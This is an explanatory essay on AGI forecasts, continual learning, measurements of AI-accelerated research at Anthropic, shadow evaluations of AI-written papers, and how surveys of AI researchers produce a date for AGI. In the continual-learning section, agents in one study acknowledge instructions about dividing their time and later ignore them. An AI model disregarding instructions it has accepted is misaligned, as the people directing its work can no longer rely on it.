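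The most ambitious of these tests is Hassabis's proposal to have a system derive general relativity from what was known in 1911. Most of the ingredients existed by then. Albert Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to calculate with curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Physicists still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and the equations relating that curvature to matter.

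The test's advantage over most tests of creativity is that its answer can be checked. A correct theory has to account for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit and predict twice the bending of starlight that Einstein calculated in 1911. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström soon proposed a rival theory that was consistent with special relativity but gave the wrong precession for Mercury. A system that arrived at his theory would fail the test, even though it would have done respectable physics.

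Running the test fairly would be difficult. Later facts could leak into the training data through misdated documents or modern editions of old books. The people who write the reinforcement learning exercises would know the answer and could reveal most of it in a question, for example by asking whether gravity might be a kind of geometry. There is also much less old text than new. If 500 billion usable tokens survive, they would support a model of 25 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, trained with about an eighth of the computation used for Chinchilla in 2022.

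A success would therefore be much more informative than a failure. If the system produced the theory, nobody could say that it had found the answer in its training data. If it didn't, the reason might just be that it was small and poorly trained. A second model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text written up to 1920, would help identify the reason. If that model could use general relativity correctly after reading about it, but the 1911 model couldn't discover it, this would suggest that the 1911 model lacked the ability to invent. If neither could handle the theory, the experiment would show only that both models were too weak for physics.

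## Learning from experience, and whether automated research can supply what is missing

Many sceptics consider the most important gap in current methods to be the lack of continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting new knowledge and skills during use. An LLM's weights normally stay the same after training, however long it works on a problem. Einstein, by contrast, took eight years to get from his first thought about free fall to general relativity, and in that time he learned new mathematics, published equations that turned out to be wrong, and changed his approach.

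### Sutton, Patel and Karpathy

Richard Sutton makes the most radical version of this claim. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. In his view, predicting text gives a system no goal in the world, and without a goal it has no standard for judging whether an action turned out well. Reinforcement learning provides one, but it normally stops before anyone uses the model. Sutton thinks an intelligent system should learn all the time, with no need for a separate training phase. He therefore regards an LLM with continual learning added as a poor starting point.

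Patel's own objection is more practical. In the essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" (2025), he described trying to use LLMs for routine work on his podcast, such as rewriting transcripts. The results were passable, but unlike a new employee, the models did not get better over time from his feedback. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. He expected very fast progress after that, because many copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned.

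Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. In response, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it could come much sooner. Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning as one of several deficits in current models. He compared a model's weights to a hazy memory of the internet and its current input to working memory, and suggested that models have nothing like sleep, during which people seem to turn the day's events into lasting knowledge. Unlike Sutton, he thinks researchers can fix these problems by building on LLMs, though with difficulty.

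### Notes and weights

A model's output depends on its input and its weights:

output = f(input, weights)

Most products that "remember" a user change only the model's input, by saving notes from earlier conversations and placing the relevant ones before the next question. Continual learning in the strict sense changes the model's weights, as training does.

Suppose an AI agent handles insurance claims, and its manager keeps correcting how it treats water damage. The agent can save a note to ask for a plumber's report before paying, which works if it finds the note when a similar claim arrives. Changing the model's weights might also improve the agent's judgement of a leaking roof, which the note doesn't mention. An experienced claims handler also knows many things that would be hard to put into a note.

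Notes also take up space in the model's input. If the agent adds 10,000 tokens of useful notes a day, it will reach a one-million-token input limit in 100 working days, and the model has to process all the notes again for every new claim. Agents therefore compress older notes into summaries and lose whatever the summaries leave out.

A different drawback of changing the weights is that a network can lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first, because the same weights had to store both. Larger networks forget less, but developers still mix old examples into new training to prevent it. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep weights fixed. One set can serve millions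 of customers cheaply, and a company can test it before release, which would be much harder if every customer's copy changed daily.

### How well the workarounds do

Proponents reply that a system may not need new weights if it has long inputs, good notes and frequent retraining. Some results from 2026 support this view. GPT-6 Astra, for example, mastered unfamiliar games and robot tasks with fixed weights by using its notes and earlier reasoning.

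Other results from the same year are less encouraging. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite an experiment in which Epoch AI had three leading models play a complex board game 30 times. The models could write down the lessons they learned, but they did not improve. In Kirgis and colleagues' own six-day projects, agents acknowledged instructions about how to divide their time and later ignored them. The researchers blame this partly on the compression of earlier material. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may do better. Still, the failures show that, besides having a notes file, a model has to recognise which lessons are worth recording and act on them days later.

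Retraining changes a model's weights, and laboratories now release new models every few months. This works well for knowledge that many customers need, such as a new programming language, but does little for an employer whose procedures are confidential or who corrected the agent this morning. Dario Amodei suggested in August 2025 that developers could train models specifically to learn from long inputs, or even update the weights while a model is reading one. Updating the weights in this way would be continual learning in the strict sense. Whether it would count as an extension of current methods depends on how one defines that phrase.

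### Scoring AGI ability by ability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and more than thirty co-authors tried to measure how much is missing. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated human adult". It uses a theory psychologists developed from how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and divides AGI into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a system's total is its percentage of AGI.

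GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, and Hiscott attribute most of the gain to images, sound, mathematics and longer inputs. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The paper gives no credit for long-term memory when a model relies on long inputs instead, which it calls a "capability contortion" because strong working memory hides the lack of lasting memory.

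Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, because this lets excellent mathematics make up for a complete lack of memory. Multiplying the ten scores together instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Fourati averages over a range of methods between these extremes, which brings GPT-5 down to 24%. Khoja and Hiscott partly concede the point, writing that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link.

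The equal weights are also arbitrary. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%, although in Patel's view it still couldn't do most jobs properly. The ten categories come from studies of people, in whom these abilities tend to go together. Nobody has established that they are a sensible way to divide up a machine's abilities.

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows what kind of progress each gap requires. Khoja and Hiscott distinguish between ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the pretrained networks behind LLMs. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people score 88.9%. They think only continual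 learning needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a system scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

GPT-5's score of 57% is dated, because the model came out in August 2025 and later models are much better at unfamiliar puzzles, where GPT-5 lost some of its points. Its zero for memory storage is less dated, because the leading models' weights still normally don't change while the models are in use.

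### The argument from automated research

Proponents of automated research can accept that current systems lack continual learning, that their world models are unreliable, and even that LLMs will never be AGI, and still expect AGI within a few years. They argue that current methods only have to produce systems that can do AI research, and that those systems would then find the missing parts.

People who cannot fly designed aeroplanes, so the sceptics' objection that a system cannot invent an ability it lacks is wrong as a general principle. The objection is much harder to dismiss if research itself requires the missing ability. Continual learning may be such an ability, because research involves months of learning from failed experiments.

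The argument also depends on research being limited more by ideas and labour than by computing power, and on each improvement in AI speeding up the next. The second condition holds only if the amount of research getting done grows faster than the amount needed for each further improvement. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency (the capability developers get from a given amount of computation) takes a year, and that each doubling also doubles the work that AI researchers get done. If every further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven, so progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. If every doubling needs 2.5 times as much research, the second takes fifteen months and progress slows down.

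Computing power affects this calculation because researchers need it to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally in a standard economic model, doubling the labour alone multiplies research output by the square root of two, or about 1.4. Even if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes slightly longer than the first. The case for an explosion of progress therefore depends on numbers that people have only recently begun to measure.

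### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

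The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put growth on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

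Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. The role of AI is less certain. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, and the reasons for its 80% figure are not public. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

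The public evidence alone is fairly weak. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum, and none of the benchmarks covers messy work that is hard to grade.

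METR's other findings make it less likely that Anthropic simply wanted to look fast, as one might suspect because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Informed outsiders had also predicted less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

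METR measured how fast people and AI make progress together, so the finding does not mean that AI does research by itself. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in stages that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

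AI capabilities grow through more training computation and better software. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

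Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must grow by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, but stresses that it could be much too high or too low. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

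The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers come from one company and the first has a very wide margin of error. Self-reported speed-ups have also been much higher than measured ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times for software developers, and an April survey in which Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of four times. METR believed its numbers were too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

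A more recent experiment avoids that problem by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot is good evidence that newer models help researchers more, at least on a task where success can be timed. It does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

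Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's results as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then explode. A twofold acceleration without more computing power is hard to reconcile with the strictest claims that experiments limit the pace of research. Experiments could still become the limit later, when labour is far more plentiful relative to chips. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, and discovering them would require ever larger training runs. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck ahead, which is evidence against both possibilities, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement.

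### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward. They combined METR's two estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). The same calculation with the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give only about 1.3.

In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. He had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his coauthors on the update all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

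They used several methods, which produced these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the research speed-up from each added index point | July or December 2027 |
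| Extend the speed-up that researchers report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Run their full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement does little to confirm that data. The full model gives a later date when it must also match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May.

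Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the earlier model failed highly preliminary, and say that researchers' own reports of a speed-up may be too optimistic. Their conclusion also changed a lot because of one new source. In August they estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of their *AI 2027* scenario. In November they put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. A large change is reasonable if METR is right, but outsiders can't check the evidence that would justify it.

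### Two unpublished papers

The best evidence on the other side concerns research that no computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was how the personas that LLMs adopt are structured and how developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for its own computation and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

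The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not find the answers online, and each reviewer had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is far less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

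The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

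The agents ran into trouble when those ideas did not work immediately. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial data, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and spent its remaining days on a paper arguing that no such approach would work. One reviewer called this inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers criticised successive drafts for many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

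A researcher has to learn from experience in these situations. The agents could see the criticism, often stated explicitly, but did not change course. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on an early belief.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. But the team published the reviews and logs, and faults such as exceeding the page limit do not depend on a reviewer's taste. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was given the second question, it repeated most of the same failures, though it found better data. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days.

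Opus 4.8 was not the strongest model available at the time, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A computer can check a proof like that, but on work that needs judgement, the newer models still fell short in tests METR and Epoch AI ran in November. Neither test repeated the shadow evaluations, so it remains unclear whether today's best models would still fail them.

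The shadow evaluations and METR's estimate are compatible. AI could double the rate of progress at Anthropic, where people choose the questions, notice when an approach is failing, and hand over the engineering, while the same AI writes a bad paper when left alone for six days. The two results do conflict over what to expect next. If AI's judgement improves along with its other abilities, people will soon be unnecessary, but if it doesn't, the shortage of human attention will limit progress, and the speed-up will level off once AI has taken over the rest of the work. Much progress in AI may also come from improving a measurable score, which agents already do well, and poor judgement about open questions would then matter less. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development is like that.

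### AI as a normal technology

Two members of that core team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

This view fits AI laboratories poorly, because a laboratory can start using a tool the day it invents it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many abilities depend on unwritten knowledge that people can get only by acting in the world and seeing what happens, and this argument applies to laboratories too. Self-driving cars improved through years of cautious driving on public roads, and more computation could not have replaced all of it. Even if automated researchers invented an excellent method for continual learning in a week, the systems using it would still have to spend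 time in hospitals, courts and factories to learn from them. The argument is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a system can practise at the speed of a computer.

### Would matching human researchers be enough?

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. This meant AI advancing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured by effective computation, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in software. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

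METR then asked what they would think if tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, and the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. Both groups would have learned very little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks with a fixed score, since many of them already expected it. Most of the experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters still doubted that the acceleration would happen.

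The pilot is weak evidence about the true probability because it had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by orders of magnitude. Participants also answered before anyone had measured a twofold acceleration at a leading company, and would probably give higher numbers now. Their answers are more useful for showing which evidence each side would accept. The month-long project brought the two groups within a few points of each other, and the shadow evaluations are a shorter version of the same test. If agents began to produce papers that the original authors would accept, the superforecasters' main reason for expecting less than the experts would largely disappear. The two groups would still disagree about the consequences. For events such as a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the experts' median estimates were all above 18% and the superforecasters'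 were all below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold acceleration did not close that gap.

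## How surveys of conference authors produce a date for AGI

The date people usually quote as the AI field's own view comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which AI Impacts surveys authors at leading conferences. Its best-known result, from 2023, is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. AI Impacts calculated that year by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The same procedure gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost identical.

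Polls on the subject are much older than ESPAI. The British computer scientist Donald Michie questioned 67 colleagues in the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of four expert groups, who gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2040 to 2050, using a definition weaker than ESPAI's.

### Who gets an invitation and who answers

AI Impacts surveyed authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In October 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part.

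That is an ordinary response rate for such a large survey, but the results could still be biased if people with certain opinions were more likely to answer. One commenter on Katja Grace's forum summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had never opened the survey. Grace, who leads the project, answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (October 2025). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few people can have quit because they disliked what they saw.

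AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not responded. Women took part at 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the journal version of the 2023 paper that most other groups responded at similar rates. Asian-educated researchers expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so their lower response rate affects the dates, but only slightly. If 40% of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, about 34% of respondents would have, and the six-point gap would shift a simple average by less than a year.

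Comparing backgrounds cannot show whether people with different opinions stayed away, because a researcher who finds the subject silly may ignore the invitation while a colleague with the same background accepts it. In AI Impacts' one check on opinions, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That is reassuring about the extinction figure, but it does not test the dates.

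### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks about timing in two formats, and each respondent sees only one of them. In the fixed-probabilities format, people say how many years it will be until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Either way, each person supplies three points, each linking a year to a probability.

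The analysts then fit a smooth curve to those points, so that they can read off a probability for any year. They use the gamma distribution, in which the probability density at t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points, so a program picks the one with the smallest squared errors in probability. Finally, the analysts average everybody's probabilities for each future year. The year in which this average reaches 50% becomes the headline.

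Suppose three people answer in the fixed-probabilities format:

| Respondent | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 15, 50 | 60% | 75% |
| Ben | 3, 20, 66 | 50% | 65% |
| Carla | 30, 200, 660 | 7% | 10% |
| Average | | 39% | 50% |

I chose their answers to fit the simplest gamma curve, in which k is 1. The chance within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years at which the person puts the chance at 50%.

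Ben, the middle respondent, puts the chance at 50% after 20 years. The averaged curve has reached only 39% by then and takes 30 years to reach 50%, because Carla's curve adds almost nothing to the average for decades. The difference grows at higher probabilities. Ben's curve reaches 80% after 46 years, and the averaged curve does so after about 150.

Averaging curves does limit the influence of extreme answers. If Carla's 50% year were 2,000 years away instead of 200, the averaged curve would reach 50% after 34 years instead of 30, while the direct average of the three 50% years would rise from 78 years to 678. Real answers can be more extreme than Carla's. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023, in which the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

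The forecast also depends heavily on the format of the question. People asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Forecasts for single jobs showed a similar gap. Respondents asked how likely machines were to be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%, but about 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier. People may be reluctant to give a high probability to any date that someone else proposes, but nobody has established the cause. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

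### How the date has moved

Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace described the forecast as about eight years shorter, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. The forecasts changed much more in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI, to 2047, and 48 years earlier for FAOL, from 2164 to 2116.

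Both surveys used the same formats, so format cannot explain the change. Adding new conferences doesn't seem to explain it either, according to Grace and colleagues. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than forecasts for AI in general. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner and 11 later than before, and the average date moved only one year earlier.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the report in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title indicates that expected dates had moved earlier again. The answers were 21 months old when the report came out, so they don't show current expert opinion or reflect most of the progress described in earlier sections. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*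 that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054.

### HLMI in 2047, full automation in 2116

The 2023 survey's forecast for FAOL is 69 years later than its forecast for HLMI, which is strange. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, so if jobs consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

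Taken literally, the two answers imply a very odd future. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect AI to be better than people at everything, including AI research, for two generations before it can do every job.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who expects a war or a ban on AI research could therefore give a later date for FAOL. But in the fixed-years format, the median chance was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50 years. Disruption could explain that whole difference only if respondents were pessimistic enough to think it at least 80% likely.

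Another possibility is that people think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The survey contains some evidence against this. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. If they had been thinking mainly of robots' clumsiness, they would have named manual jobs such as plumbing. The most common category was instead computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

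That exercise may explain part of the gap. Respondents also had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated before they came to FAOL. Someone who has just thought about how a machine would replace a surgeon has a concrete obstacle in mind, while a question about "every task" is abstract enough to answer quickly. If this is the explanation, it is unclear which answer deserves more trust, because thinking about examples may make people more careful or may make them dwell on the hardest case.

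Respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually automate every job, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Assuming that HLMI exists, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within 30 years of it. That is hard to reconcile with a 69-year wait before machines are *able* to do every job, but it fits a long wait before employers use them.

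The last two explanations seem the most plausible, and an experiment could distinguish them from the others. AI Impacts could put the questions about surgeons and truck drivers before the HLMI question for a random half of respondents, and add the assumption about undisrupted science to the FAOL question for another random half. Until someone runs this experiment, the survey doesn't support a single date for human-level AI.

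### What happens when someone else analyses the answers

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the results depended on the analysts' choices. He estimated that more than 15% of the fitted curves matched the respondents' answers extremely poorly. One respondent, for example, gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Still, the aggregate result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma distribution with curves that passed through all three points.

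The averaging method matters more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the invented example, the median would give Ben's 20 years. For HLMI and FAOL separately, this leaves the 50% years about the same and mainly changes the early and late parts of the curve. Under the original method, the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until the year 2843, for the same reason that Carla's answer delays the average in the example. Adamczewski doesn't claim that the median is right, and rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

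His most important finding is that respondents' implied chances of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. A 50% chance around the end of the century therefore comes from averaging people who are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived with people who are almost certain that it won't have, so it doesn't show that the typical researcher is unsure. Opinions about HLMI are less polarised but still vary widely. Even so, only 10% of respondents thought that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

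The charts in the original papers can hide how much respondents disagreed, because the shaded band around the average shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. The band became narrower in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more.

Adamczewski also combined HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, weighting them equally. The table shows how many dates the same survey can produce.

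| 2023 answers used | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents name a year | 2040 |
| HLMI, respondents give probabilities for set years | 2057 |
| HLMI, both formats | 2047 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median (Adamczewski) | 2073 |
| FAOL, both formats | 2116 |

He would prefer to drop the 50% year and report that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Giving two dates is clearly better because it shows that the forecast covers a wide range. Merging the two questions is harder to defend, because if respondents understood FAOL to mean adoption, the combined figure averages answers to different questions.

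He merges them because when researchers report two results, readers nearly always pick the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 paper. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Newspapers and websites did much the same. VentureBeat, for instance, based its headline on a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years. Even Grace's summary of the 2022 survey led with HLMI, though she admitted in the same sentence that leaving out FAOL was biased.

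### Do AI researchers know when AGI will come?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish at AI conferences are experts in building AI, and that few of them study forecasting. They add that the answers differ so much that most must be far from the truth. But they argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be good, as when a crowd estimates the weight of an ox.

Combining many forecasts works when individual errors cancel out. The effects of wording don't, because they push most respondents in the same direction, and a larger sample makes the result more precise without removing that bias. AI Impacts reduces the problem by using several wordings and reporting them all, but averaging a date of 2040 with a date of 2057 gives the right answer only if the two formats are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. The effect of wording can be far larger for unlikely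 events. In a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave extinction risks nearly a million times lower than others did. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, and notes that nobody seems to have repeated the result.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for predictions hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

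Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone relies on assumptions about what AI will do. She argues that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision, though she agrees that the numbers are only rough estimates. The charge of hiding uncertainty is partly unfair, because every respondent gives a range of probabilities and AI Impacts publishes the data, which let Adamczewski find the two clusters. The criticism applies much better to other people's use of the survey, since they usually quote only the 2047 date.

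O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 AI preprint authors, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The analysed responses represent 4.3% of those invited, compared with 15% for ESPAI, so their results are more vulnerable to the bias that critics suspect in AI Impacts' work.

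One survey of AI researchers covered benefits, harms and worries rather than dates, partly in the same words as earlier surveys of the British public. About 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. When asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", the researchers most often named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk.

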